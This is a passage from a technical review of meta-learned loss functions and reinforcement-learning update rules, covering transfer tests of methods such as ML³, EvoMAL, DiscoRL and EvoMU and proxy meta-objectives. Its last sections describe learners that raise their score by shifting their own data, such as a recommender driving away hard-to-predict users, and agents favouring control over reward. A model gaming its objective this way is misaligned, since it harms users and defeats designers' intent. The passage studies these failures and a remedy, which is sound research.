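The shift was fairly mild for the loss, however. The ants started at random rotations, so they had probably already needed to walk in many directions relative to their own bodies. The loss also had information about where to go. The paper's main text lists the goal's position among its inputs, while the appendix lists the reward and says that the ant does not observe the target. Either way, the test does not show how a loss without such information would behave when the goal moves.

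Another test changed the length of training. The hopper's loss was learned using inner loops of 128 policy updates, and the researchers then trained new hoppers on it for 1,536 updates. The return declined after the usual 128 updates and eventually crashed. The tasks and the model were the same, but the search had never scored an agent past update 128. The loss also did not receive the reward, so the falling return could not affect the updates.

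Houthooft and colleagues repaired this by changing meta-training. They started each inner loop from a randomly chosen policy that had already trained in an earlier round, instead of from random weights. The outer loop could then score the loss's effect on competent hoppers, and hoppers that trained on the new loss kept improving past update 128. This is good evidence that the missing conditions had caused the crash, but the test does not show how much further the repaired loss would work.

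The crash looks like a learning failure, but the return alone cannot rule out a goal failure. Ruling that out would require watching the hoppers and checking whether the learned loss kept falling while the return collapsed.

A third experiment kept the task and replaced the policy network. The search for the walker's loss had used policies with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the researchers then varied the number of layers, their size and the activation function. The new policies learned less well than the originals but still learned to walk, so the learning failure was mild. A goal failure is unlikely, since the reward was for forward speed and the walkers moved forward.

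None of the changes took the loss far from its original family of tasks. Houthooft and colleagues thought a loss learned for making an ant walk left and right would probably be useless for a game like Space Invaders, whereas a standard hand-written loss can train agents for both. They described this as trading generality for performance.

### ML³ on new targets and new data

Bechtle and colleagues ran a similar test of direction with ML³, whose loss is also a neural network. They meta-trained it to move a point to targets on the right side of a plane, then gave it targets on the left, and the trained policies reached those too. The plotted paths would have shown a goal failure if the loss had only learned to reward moving right. But this loss receives the target's position as an input, which again makes the shift easier.

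For a simulated robot arm and an ant, they also meta-trained the loss with two-layer policies and used it to train policies with other numbers of layers. Performance varied much less between the four architectures than between tasks. The loss transferred better here than it did for the walker, but the change was also smaller, since only the number of layers differed.

In the supervised experiments, meta-training used a single task. For regression, this was a sine curve with an amplitude of 1. The ten test curves had amplitudes between 0.2 and 5 and different horizontal shifts, so many of the correct outputs lay outside the meta-training range. For classification, the task was to distinguish two handwritten digits, and the tests used four other tasks of this kind. In both cases, models improved more per gradient step with the learned loss than with the ordinary one.

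These are successes, but the size of the advantage is hard to interpret. Training used a learning rate of 0.001 with both losses. If that rate was too low for the ordinary loss, a learned loss could perform better only because it produced larger gradients. For instance, multiplying squared error by 10 has the same effect on plain gradient descent as multiplying the learning rate by 10. Tuning the rate separately for each loss would have made the comparison fairer.

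One ML³ loss did badly on new data. The model had to predict the forces that move a robot arm, using an estimate of the arm's inertia. With a two-joint arm, the loss whose meta-objective was the squared error of the forces gave the worst predictions on new movements, worse than using squared error itself as the training loss. The loss whose meta-objective was the squared error of the inertia estimate gave the best. Bechtle and colleagues explain that errors in the forces alone did not contain enough information to learn a useful loss. This is a learning failure, and it seems to come more from the uninformative meta-objective than from the new movements.

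### From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100

*Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning* (Raymond, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger supervised study. Its method, EvoMAL, evolves formulas for losses and tunes their coefficients by gradient descent. The researchers compared it with ML³, with TaylorGLO, which evolves the coefficients of a polynomial, and with GP-LFL, which evolves formulas without tuning their coefficients. Each method searched for losses on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes. The researchers then used the best of five losses from each method, unchanged, to train the same type of network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

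The table gives the average percentage of wrong answers on CIFAR-100 over five runs. Cross-entropy is the hand-written baseline.

| Network | Cross-entropy | ML³ | TaylorGLO | GP-LFL | EvoMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 52.62 | 77.35 | 55.43 | 53.29 | 53.24 |
| VGG-16 | 30.25 | 31.71 | 31.55 | 31.71 | 31.15 |
| AllCNN-C | 28.30 | 28.17 | 41.91 | 28.49 | 28.07 |
| ResNet-18 | 24.74 | 60.00 | 24.36 | 23.73 | 23.26 |
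| PreResNet | 29.08 | 28.38 | 29.93 | 28.39 | 28.99 |
| WideResNet | 22.93 | 24.48 | 22.85 | 22.76 | 22.38 |
| SqueezeNet | 31.78 | 34.02 | 31.78 | 33.43 | 31.66 |

Every learned loss did worse than cross-entropy with AlexNet and VGG-16 in the transfer test, although every method had beaten it with both networks on CIFAR-10. Raymond and colleagues conclude that the search had probably meta-overfitted the losses to CIFAR-10. For EvoMAL, the evidence of this is weaker with AlexNet than with VGG-16, because its 0.62-point deficit with AlexNet is smaller than the usual variation between baseline runs.

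EvoMAL's losses beat cross-entropy with the other five networks, but only the gains with ResNet-18 and WideResNet are large compared with the variation between runs. ML³ failed much more seriously when its ResNet-18 losses were transferred from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. They had reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 6.58% to 5.84%, but on CIFAR-100 the best of them gave an error of 60%, more than twice that of cross-entropy. The result was similar in all five runs, so a single unlucky start does not explain it.

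The bad results are probably learning failures. Random guessing would be wrong 99% of the time, so even the ResNet-18 trained on the ML³ loss had learned a good deal about the images. But the study reported only error rates, not the final values of the learned losses, so a goal failure could have gone unnoticed.

A learned loss can also perform poorly without a change of dataset. Raymond and colleagues searched for losses on CIFAR-100 with another network, PyramidNet, and used them on the same dataset. All four methods still did worse than cross-entropy, with EvoMAL at 26.64% error against 25.27%. For the three evolutionary methods, training length still differed, because the search scored candidates after only 500 training steps and the final networks trained for longer.

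A loss that does better in short training runs can do worse in full training. With AlexNet on CIFAR-10, TaylorGLO's losses scored slightly better than EvoMAL's during the search, but networks fully trained with them made more errors. Raymond and colleagues suggest that some losses act like a change in the learning rate, which speeds up early training without necessarily producing a better final model. They tested this by training AllCNN-C at a range of learning rates. At low rates, EvoMAL's advantage over cross-entropy was artificially large. At a nearly optimal rate it was smaller but consistent, and at high rates some runs failed to converge. The same effect may account for part of ML³'s advantage on the sine curves.

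### Neural and symbolic losses

ML³'s neural losses did worse than cross-entropy in five of the seven transfers, and EvoMAL's symbolic losses did worse in two. Raymond and colleagues take this as support for an earlier finding that symbolic losses often generalise better than neural ones.

A neural loss may transfer poorly to tasks with more classes because it receives unfamiliar inputs. At the start of training, a network with 10 classes gives each class a probability of about 10%, while a network with 100 classes gives each about 1%. A logarithm behaves predictably at small probabilities, whether or not they were common during the search, but a neural loss's output for unfamiliar inputs depends on weights that the search did little to tune for them.

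But the losses also differed in how the researchers selected them. ML³ adjusted its loss after a single training step from random weights, so the loss was tuned very little on networks that were already good. EvoMAL also tuned its losses on single steps, but it then used each candidate to train a network for 500 steps and discarded those that did badly. Selecting neural losses by 500-step runs would separate the two explanations. *Evolved Policy Gradients* scored its neural losses after full training runs, and the ant's loss transferred well. The ML³ losses did poorly even without transfer. On three regression datasets, they did worse than squared error on the same data they had been learned for, with almost twice the error on Boston house prices.

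A formula has another advantage, which is that people can read it before they use it. One of the regression losses that EvoMAL found is, with its coefficients left out,

M = (f_θ(x) − min(max(y, −1), 1))²

This is the squared error with the right answer y cut off at −1 and 1. Raymond and colleagues interpret the cut-off as protection against outliers, which makes sense for the rescaled data they used. If all right answers lie between −1 and 1, the formula is identical to the squared error, so the two would give the same results in any search.

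If someone used this formula for the sine curves from the ML³ test, the loss where the curve reaches 5 would be (f_θ(x) − 1)², which is lowest at a prediction of 1. A network that minimised it perfectly would draw a wave with its peaks and troughs cut off at 1 and −1. This would be a goal failure that better training would not fix. Nobody ran this experiment, but the result follows from the formula. With a neural loss, an engineer would have to think of testing a right answer of 5 to find the failure.

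A learned loss can look odd and still be good. Another EvoMAL loss penalises confident correct answers more than hesitant correct ones. Raymond and colleagues argue that this discourages overconfidence, much like label smoothing, which engineers often use on purpose.

### Losses for language models

For language models, published tests mostly concern losses for fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues reported in 2024 that DiscoPOP, a loss GPT-4 had found by trial and error, also worked on tasks outside the search. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, from the same year, is weaker evidence about frozen losses because the researchers transferred a design principle they had picked out themselves, rather than a learned loss. Their search trained simulated robots on pairs of better and worse movements and scored the robots by the true reward. The best losses kept pushing a policy towards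 the better movement even after that movement had become the more likely of the two. The researchers designed a new loss for language models around this observation, and it significantly outperformed existing losses.

In *EvoMU*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) ran a stricter test using unlearning, which means training a language model further so that it stops reproducing certain material but keeps its other abilities. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote candidate losses as code. Each candidate could use only the average log-probabilities that the current model and a reference model gave to the answers to be forgotten and the answers to be kept. The search fine-tuned a model with each of 65 candidates and scored the result by averaging a forgetting score and a utility score.

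Some early candidate losses increased the probability of the text that the model was supposed to forget. These losses clearly specified the wrong goal, but the search measured forgetting directly, and none of them reached the final generation.

Batorski and Swoboda then took the loss they had found on TOFU-5%, a benchmark that requires a model to forget 5% of a set of invented authors, and applied it unchanged elsewhere. On TOFU-10%, which doubles that share, they used a model with 1 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. Utility was 0.58, the same as with a loss they had searched for on TOFU-10% itself. The model kept somewhat more of the wording it should have forgotten, but the loss transferred well overall.

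The loss also transferred to WMDP, where a model has to unlearn hazardous knowledge of biology. It raised the share of wrong answers on the hazardous questions from 27% to 67%, while a loss made for WMDP raised it to 75%. However, the model trained with the transferred loss scored 62% on general knowledge, compared with 53% for the other model. If both measures count equally, as in the search, the transferred loss averages 64.5% and the other 64%. Which loss is better depends on how dangerous the remaining hazardous knowledge is.

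The results were worse on MUSE, a benchmark with longer texts. One part requires a model to forget certain BBC news articles. On a test of knowledge from those articles, a model that had never trained on them scored 33.3, the model with the transferred loss scored 64.2, and a model with a loss made for MUSE scored 51.2. Another measure, for which 0 is ideal, tests whether outsiders can detect that the articles were in the training data. It was −99.8 with the transferred loss and 4.4 with the loss made for MUSE. However, the model with the transferred loss did slightly better on the articles it was supposed to remember.

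Learning failure is the better label here, because the training mostly failed to remove the articles. Unlike in a typical learning failure, the model is still competent, but it was already competent before unlearning began, so this is little evidence about the loss. On the other part of MUSE, which uses the Harry Potter novels, the transferred loss did worse than the specific one on both forgetting and utility.

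The type of text probably matters more than the model, since the news test used a model of the same size and family as the original search. Batorski and Swoboda attribute the drop to the difference between short answers and long memorised passages, and recommend losses made for each dataset. In *Meta-Learning with Task-Adaptive Loss Function for Few-Shot Learning*, Baik, Choi and colleagues (2021) had argued that a fixed loss may work poorly on new tasks, and proposed one that adapts to each task.

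This design detects a goal failure better than most because it scores forgetting and utility separately. Gradient ascent, a simple hand-written method that lowers the probability of the unwanted text, scored 0 for memory of the news articles to be forgotten and also 0 for the articles to be kept. If only the average of the two scores were reported, this ruined model would look about as good as one that had forgotten nothing, since each does perfectly on one half and fails the other.

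Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more broadly in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*. Language-model agents wrote parts of learning algorithms, including losses, and could try them on some datasets. The researchers then scored the resulting algorithms on datasets the agents had never seen. They used Elo ratings, a measure of relative strength also used in chess. DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of three open-weight models from 2025, was 98 points behind the standard algorithms on the known datasets and 146 points behind on the hidden ones. The gap also grew for Devstral2, from 181 to 216 points, but shrank for GPT-OSS 120B, from 237 to 213.

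Goldie and colleagues see signs of meta-overfitting in this. The ratings are only indirect evidence about losses, because they also reflect other components such as optimizers and network designs. Each rating is also uncertain by about 20 points. Some programs failed to run, often because the agents had hard-coded the dimensions of the known datasets, which is a very simple learning failure. A goal failure would not show up in the ratings, because the ratings depend only on which algorithm scored higher.

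In another experiment, a second language model revised the agent's instructions 30 times, using between one and 30 different tasks. On the known datasets, the instructions from five tasks were rated highest, at 1,063 against 1,047 for those from 30 tasks. On the hidden datasets, the instructions from 30 tasks were clearly better, at 1,067 against 978 for those from five.

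## Transfer tests of discovered reinforcement learning rules

Varied tasks matter for reinforcement learning rules too, and DiscoRL tests this on a much larger scale. Other researchers have since tested its released rule, Disco103, under conditions the search never covered. DiscoRL's rules receive the reward, unlike most of the losses in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, so they are likely to fail in different ways.

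### How DiscoRL trains an agent

A DiscoRL agent is a neural network with several outputs. Its policy gives the probability of each action, and its value estimate forecasts future reward. It also puts out lists of numbers that have no meaning when the search begins. From the rewards and the agent's own outputs, the teacher network, or meta-network, computes a target π̂ for the policy and a target ŷ for the other predictions. Apart from some auxiliary terms, the agent then minimises

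L(θ) = KL(π̂ ‖ π_θ) + KL(ŷ ‖ y_θ)

where π_θ and y_θ are its current outputs and the targets stay fixed during the step. Suppose the agent goes left with probability 0.5 and the target is 0.7. The derivative of the loss with respect to the network's score for "left" is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so a gradient step raises that score and the agent goes left more often.

The target for y affects behaviour only indirectly. The meta-network takes the predictions as input at later updates and can use them to set better policy targets. After the search, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) found that the predictions carried information about upcoming events such as large rewards, and about how random the policy would soon be.

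The meta-objective is the expected return of the agents, averaged over environments. With η for the weights of the meta-network, its gradient follows from the same chain rule as in ML³:

∇_η J(η) = E[∇_η θ · ∇_θ J(θ)]

To compute the first factor, the outer loop differentiates back through 20 agent updates.

The 20-update window moves through an agent's lifetime of thousands of updates, so the search scores agents late in training as well as early. This should help prevent late crashes like that of the hopper in *Evolved Policy Gradients*. But a benefit that takes longer than 20 updates to appear does not enter the gradient. For example, an update that makes an agent explore a distant room may only raise its return hundreds of updates later. In practice, the search therefore favors updates that improve expected return within the window.

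### From grid worlds to 103 games

DiscoRL's predecessor, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), came from a far smaller search. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) used 15 toy environments to find the rule. In most of them, agents collected objects on a grid. In the others, the agent's first action determined a reward that arrived only at the end of a chain of steps. The researchers then froze the rule and used it to train new agents on Atari games. These agents did better than humans on 14 games.

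LPG beat A2C, a standard hand-written algorithm, on most of the toy environments but did worse on Atari overall. Its agents learned slowly on Breakout and settled early on a poor policy on Yars' Revenge. Transfer to Atari improved quickly as the search used more environments, and the chains with delayed rewards helped in particular. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) makes the choice of environments part of the method.

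DeepMind's 2025 search used 57 Atari games instead of the toy tasks. New agents trained on the resulting rule, Disco57, scored 13.86 on these games, higher than with any earlier rule. The score is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, with each game scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. Because the search had used the same games, the score mainly shows that the search succeeded on its own meta-training distribution.

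The evidence of transfer comes from benchmarks whose observations and actions are very different from Atari's. Disco57 beat the published results of hand-designed methods, including DeepMind's own MuZero, on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. It was also competitive on Crafter, a survival game. Oh and colleagues add that the rules still worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than the agents in the search. Disco57 therefore transferred across tasks, model sizes and training lengths, a combination that none of the smaller learned losses had achieved.

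For Disco103, the researchers added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds, to the search. The new rule did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks, so a comparison on Atari alone would have shown little difference between them. The gains on Crafter and on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, are evidence of transfer, but those on ProcGen and DMLab-30 are not, because these were now meta-training tasks. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of variety, because the larger search also had more tasks and harder ones.

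In another comparison, the researchers searched on 57 grid worlds instead of 57 Atari games and got a much weaker rule. The bound for finitely many tasks would give both searches the same margin of error, because it depends on the number of tasks, not their content. Grid worlds are simpler than Atari games and less like the games in the tests, and either difference could explain the weaker rule.

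### A search on random games

Gaspard's GREMLIN search shows what a rule can learn from cheap artificial tasks. In each of its sixteen games, a random network supplied a fixed strategy, and another random network f scored the state of the game. The reward at each step was

r = −½ · [1 if the agent's action differs from the strategy's, otherwise 0] + ½ · f(next state)

Every episode lasted 128 steps. The whole search used about 225 million steps of agent experience, while the Disco57 search needed about 34 billion to reach its best rule.

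On four new games from the same generator, agents trained with the frozen rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, another standard hand-written algorithm. This was about as good as the result on the games used in the search. Gaspard then tested the rule on six games designed by people. The table gives the average final return of five agents per game. "Untrained rule" means the GREMLIN network before the search.

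| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN improved on the untrained rule in every game, so something useful transferred, but DQN beat it in all six. A likely reason is that the generated games gave a varying reward at every step. In Acrobot, by contrast, the agent gets the same penalty at every step until it has built up enough momentum to reach the goal. GREMLIN's five agents almost never reached it after 500,000 steps, but four of them did after 4 million. Since Gaspard ran only one search, it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to the generated games, the small budget, or luck.

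In Space Invaders, the average score obscures a split among the five GREMLIN agents. Three scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below agents trained on a rule that taught them nothing. These two may have got stuck on a useless action, which would be a learning failure, or they may have become good at something that earned no points, and the returns are consistent with both explanations.

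Breakout was one of Disco103's meta-training games, yet in Gaspard's tests Disco103 barely beat the untrained rule on it. Gaspard's agents received the contents of the game console's memory instead of images, had small networks and trained for far fewer steps than the agents in DeepMind's search. A rule can therefore face a large distribution shift even on a game it was meta-trained on. Under the same conditions, Disco103 still beat DQN on Qbert and Seaquest.

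### Other ways to search

The method of search affects transfer as well. In 2025 Goldie and colleagues compared several methods on the same learned components, including Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), which replaces part of the loss of PPO. LPO follows the mirror learning scheme, in which each update looks for the policy π that maximises

E[A(s, a)] − E[D(π)]

The advantage A, computed from the rewards, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. The drift D, the only learned part, is a penalty for moving away from the current policy. D must never be negative, and both D and its slope must be zero at the current policy, so every update starts in the direction that increases expected reward. A bad D can slow an agent down or stop it, but in theory it cannot give the agent a different goal.

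Neural-network versions of D did best on the tasks used in the search. Formulas proposed by a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, did significantly worse on these tasks but best in new environments. The model started from PPO's formula and stayed close to it, so its formulas probably kept much of PPO's generality. This is a reason to expect better transfer from a small change to a trusted rule than from a new rule with a higher meta-training score. The evidence is limited, since Goldie and colleagues ran each search once and the language model's formulas had the benefit of settings tuned for each environment.

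They also trained new networks to imitate a learned rule on artificial inputs. For LPG, this raised average scores when the rule moved from grid worlds to simplified Atari games, though with a wide margin of uncertainty. *DiscoGen* (2026), which studied language-model agents and rated algorithms on known and hidden datasets, found that the algorithms that did best in meta-training generally did not transfer well. Two that transferred especially well, one of them a loss for language modelling, had been good but not the best in meta-training.

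In contrast to the search that stayed near PPO, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, pushed their search away from known rules. Language models wrote complete update rules as code, and the researchers forbade the standard ingredients, such as learned estimates of future reward. The score of a rule f was its average over five control tasks of

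(max_t R_t(f) − L) / (U − L)

where R_t is the agent's return at time t in training, and L and U are reference values for the task. The two best rules both train a policy with short plans made in a learned model of the environment.

On five tasks outside the search, the better of the two rules, CG-FPD, had mixed results. It reached 248 on Swimmer, compared with 95 for PPO, but only 1,604 on Walker2d, where PPO reached 3,163. It tied with PPO on one task, did slightly better on another and slightly worse on the last. These tests are less strict than a test of a frozen loss, because Sygkounas and colleagues first tuned the rules' internal constants for each task. They also observed that, with both winning rules, agents often failed to keep their best performance until the end of training. The formula explains this weakness, because it counts only the best moment in training and a rule's score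 does not drop if its agents later get worse.

The other winning rule, DF-CWP-CP, includes a controllability term, which favours situations the agent can influence. This term could play the same role as colour did in the maze loss. It helps or does no harm in tasks where control and reward go together, but elsewhere an agent might give up reward to stay in control. DF-CWP-CP did worse than CG-FPD on four of the five new tasks and tied on the fifth. Pursuing control at the expense of reward could explain this, but so could poor learning, and the returns do not show what the agents were doing.

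### Partners that also learn

All of DiscoRL's meta-training games had a single learner. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, put agents trained on Disco103 beside partners that were also learning, and compared them with MAPPO, a hand-designed version of PPO for teams. To separate the contributions of agent and partner, they saved both before and after training and tried all four combinations. Let J₁₀ be the return of the trained agent with the untrained partner, J₀₁ the reverse, and J₀₀ and J₁₁ the returns when neither or both have trained. Then

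J₁₁ − J₀₀ = (J₁₀ − J₀₀) + (J₀₁ − J₀₀) + (J₁₁ − J₁₀ − J₀₁ + J₀₀)

The terms on the right are the agent's own contribution, the partner's, and the part that appears only when both have trained.

In a navigation task where each agent has to reach its own goal, the team's return rose by 1.066 in about 131,000 steps. The agent's own contribution was −0.119, meaning that the trained agent did worse than an untrained one when paired with the partner it had started with. All of the team's gain came from the other two terms. The rule did increase its reward, which depended on the team that was actually playing, but the rising return did not mean that the agent would be useful in other teams.

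With eight times as much training, the agent did become useful to others, and Disco103 overtook MAPPO in team return by 1.83 to 1.74, a barely significant lead. But the Disco103 teams got all their members to their goals in only 68% of episodes, compared with 95% for the MAPPO teams. With unfamiliar partners, the figures were 46% and 95%. Luo and Li attribute this to compromises in which the agents stay close to their goals without all arriving. If the designers want every agent to arrive, the return is a misleading score here, because a rule can raise it without achieving that. MAPPO had the same reward, so the reward alone does not explain the difference.

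In another task, simulated agents flew in formation, where one can shelter another from the wind. The agent's partner learned in both conditions of the experiment. With feedback, it learned from flying with the agent; without feedback, it learned from a separate copy of the world, so the agent could not influence how it changed. Disco103's average return over training was about 0.3 with feedback at every sheltering strength. Without feedback, its return fell to −0.17 with no sheltering and to −0.49 with the strongest sheltering. MAPPO's return stayed between 0.45 and 0.56 throughout.

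This looks like a learning failure, since agents trained without the feedback also did worse with unfamiliar partners than they had before training. Luo and Li point out that Disco103 doesn't account for how its updates will change the partner, a skill it could not have learned from single-player games. But MAPPO doesn't account for this either, so the explanation is incomplete. Removing the feedback also changed how competent the partners became, and the two systems differ in more than their update rules.

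Luo and Li also used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and score by delivering soup. When agents played with their training partners, MAPPO scored 18.5 and Disco103 scored 2.8. With ten unfamiliar partners, MAPPO's score fell to 3.0 and Disco103's rose to 10.0. The MAPPO agents had learned routines that suited one partner but put them in the way of others. They and their new partners spent 28% of the time colliding or blocking each other, compared with 13% for Disco103.

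So Disco103 transferred better to new partners, but partly because training with it did less harm. Before any training, both kinds of agent scored about 13 with the same partners. Some of these partners could cook and deliver soup alone, and an untrained agent mostly didn't get in their way. Training with Disco103 lowered the score by 3.4 points, and training with MAPPO lowered it by 9.8. The Disco103 agent scored 2.8 points with its own partner, which suggests that it had learned little of the game and so had few habits that would clash with a new partner's.

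### Whether the rule follows the reward

LPG and DiscoRL have less need than a reward-free loss to store a goal in their own weights. At each step, LPG receives the reward, an end-of-episode marker, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and the agent's predictions. It does not receive the agent's observations, so it could learn a preference for red things only indirectly, through the predictions. In 2020, Oh and colleagues made a similar argument but warned that a learned rule could still pick up unintended biases from its training environments.

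The most direct check is to change the reward and see whether agents' behaviour changes with it. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) did this with Disco103 in small test environments. The sign of the reward flipped partway through training, so agents had to seek what they had learned to avoid. Agents trained with Disco103 and with A2C both ended with nearly perfect scores. If Disco103 had learned a fixed goal from its 103 games, it would have kept training agents towards the old behaviour, and their scores would have shown this because that behaviour was now the worst one available.

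How much a transfer test proves depends on the difficulty of the new task. In Catch, one of Luo's test games, the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball, and random play misses about seven balls in eight. If the reward flips so that misses are rewarded, an agent that forgets how to catch will score close to the best possible.

Luo also multiplied all rewards in Catch by a constant, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Disco103's weights stay frozen, but the rule keeps a memory between updates, so its targets can adapt during an agent's life. With this memory, agents scored at least 0.8, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play, for every multiplier tested from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo erased the memory after each update, agents reached 0.8 only for multipliers from 1 to 1,000. The failures at small multipliers are learning failures, since the goal had not changed.

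Comparisons of learning speed can also mislead when the systems keep different amounts of old data. After Luo reversed the controls in Catch, Disco103's agents seemed to recover much better than DQN's, but DQN was learning from a store of 100,000 past steps, many of them from before the change. With a store of about 29,000 steps, DQN did slightly better than Disco103.

Rules that receive the reward can still distort it. In the grid worlds used to discover LPG, every object was worth 1 or −1, so a rule that used only the sign of a reward would have done just as well there as one that also used its size. Suppose an agent in a new game can collect an object worth 1 every two steps or an object worth 10 every ten steps. The 10-point objects bring in 1 point per step and the 1-point objects bring in 0.5. A rule that uses only the sign counts each object as 1, which makes the 1-point objects worth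 0.5 per step and the 10-point objects worth 0.1, so the agent learns to collect the 1-point objects.

This would be a goal failure, but a results table would show only half the best possible score, which a slow learner might also get. Luo's tests would not expose it either, because a rule that uses only the signs of rewards passes the sign-flip test and is unaffected when every reward is multiplied by 1,000. Disco103 is less likely to have this fault, because its games had rewards of many sizes and DiscoRL's predictions single out large rewards. To rule it out, researchers would need a game that offers large and small rewards at different rates, and would need to record which ones the agents pursue.

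## Experiments in which the meta-objective is itself a proxy

If the meta-objective does not measure what the designers want, the learned loss can disappoint them even on the tasks, models and training lengths used in the search. Designers rarely choose such a meta-objective carelessly. The score they would prefer may take too long to compute or need thousands of human judgements, so they use one that is easier to obtain and usually agrees with it.

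### Scores taken too early

Most searches save computation by scoring models after only part of a training run. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) found in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that this skews the search in a predictable direction. They studied searches for learning rates, but the bias can also affect searches for losses, because some learned losses act like a change in the learning rate.

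Their model problem is a bowl-shaped loss whose lowest point jumps about at random from step to step, much as a network's loss does when each step uses a different small batch of data. The bowl is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. A version with two parameters is small enough to work through:

loss = ½(θ₁ − c)² + ½ · 0.01 · θ₂²

The noise c has mean 0 and variance 1, so the best setting is θ₁ = θ₂ = 0. A gradient step with learning rate α multiplies θ₂ by 1 − 0.01α. If A is the average of θ₁², the step changes it to

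A_new = (1 − α)²A + α²

The first term is what remains of the old error, and the second is noise that the step adds. On average, the loss exceeds its minimum by ½A + 0.005θ₂². Suppose training starts with A = 1 and θ₂ = 10. This excess is then 1.0, half of it from each direction.

A greedy schedule chooses each learning rate to make the next loss as low as possible. In this example, it uses rates of about 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which average out the noise in θ₁, and the rate soon falls to about 0.02. A patient schedule keeps the rate at 1 for 200 steps, then lowers it to 1/2, 1/3, and so on down to 1/51. After 10 steps, the excess is about 0.5 under the greedy schedule and about 0.9 under the patient one, so a search that scored them at that point would keep the greedy one. After 250 steps, the excess is 0.43 under the greedy schedule and 0.018 under the patient one. Lowering the rate early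 quickly reduces the loss in the steep direction, but the steps are then too small to make much progress in the flat one.

Wu and colleagues ran a version with 1,000 parameters. A schedule tuned for the loss at step 250 reached a loss of 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed rate and 63.86 for the greedy schedule. They also proved that the greedy choice is optimal if the bowl has the same curvature and noise in every direction. Earlier work had shown that it is also optimal for a bowl without noise. Neural-network training usually has both noise and uneven curvature.

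The bias also appeared in a small network that classified handwritten digits. The researchers searched for the best starting learning rate and speed of decay, scoring the network after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. They then trained it for 20,000 steps with the best settings from each search. The settings chosen at 100 steps led to a final training loss more than 1,000 times as high as those chosen at 20,000, although the difference in classification error was smaller.

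Improving the search would not have helped. In some early trials, a weak search got stuck at settings that happened to work well over a full run, and a stronger search would have left them for settings with a better short-run score but worse final models. Moving the scoring window along as training proceeds, as DiscoRL does with its window of 20 updates, is not enough either. Wu and colleagues tried this with a window of five steps, and the learning rates still quickly fell to very small values.

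Short-horizon bias can be blamed on the meta-objective, even though a longer run is a distribution shift. The greedy schedule neglects θ₂ from the first steps, while it still has the better score, and the search correctly chooses it by the criterion that people gave it. By contrast, when the hopper in *Evolved Policy Gradients* crashed beyond its usual training length, the trouble began past the point where the search stopped scoring.

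### Scores that a model can raise by changing its data

Scoring over more steps reduces short-horizon bias, but it also lets slower effects count towards the score, including some the designers may not want. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can score higher by predicting better, or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. Training the recommender only on its latest error doesn't push it towards driving users away, but an outer loop that compares recommenders after many steps does.

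The outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their weights, and randomly changes the learning rates.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, and its loss is the squared error. The intended answer is to predict 0 for both. But if its second prediction exceeds 0.5, the first number will be 0 on the next step. If each number has a variance of 1, the intended predictions give an average loss of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts 0 for the first number and slightly more than 0.5 for the second has an average loss of only about 1.25 after the first step. Gradient descent on the current error still leads to the intended answer, because the reduction in loss comes one step later.

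The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The agent learns only from its immediate reward, so it should always defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it means later rewards have influenced the agent.

The basic learners passed both tests almost every time without an outer loop, but they often failed with population-based training, especially in large populations with short intervals between copying. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that gains from its effect on later steps, and frequent copying spreads that learner.

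Agents sometimes cooperated even when the outer loop compared them after every step. Krueger and colleagues suspected this was because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and is therefore collecting the bonus. They tested this explanation using Q-learning with no outer loop. The agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point. They also tried an outer loop that adjusted agents using gradient estimates instead of copying them. This produced cooperation only when the loop added up rewards over more than one step, which supports the simpler explanation that scoring agents over more steps reveals later benefits.

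The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the bonus, so the cooperator gains no advantage in the comparison. Context swapping brought the results of both tests close to those without an outer loop, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

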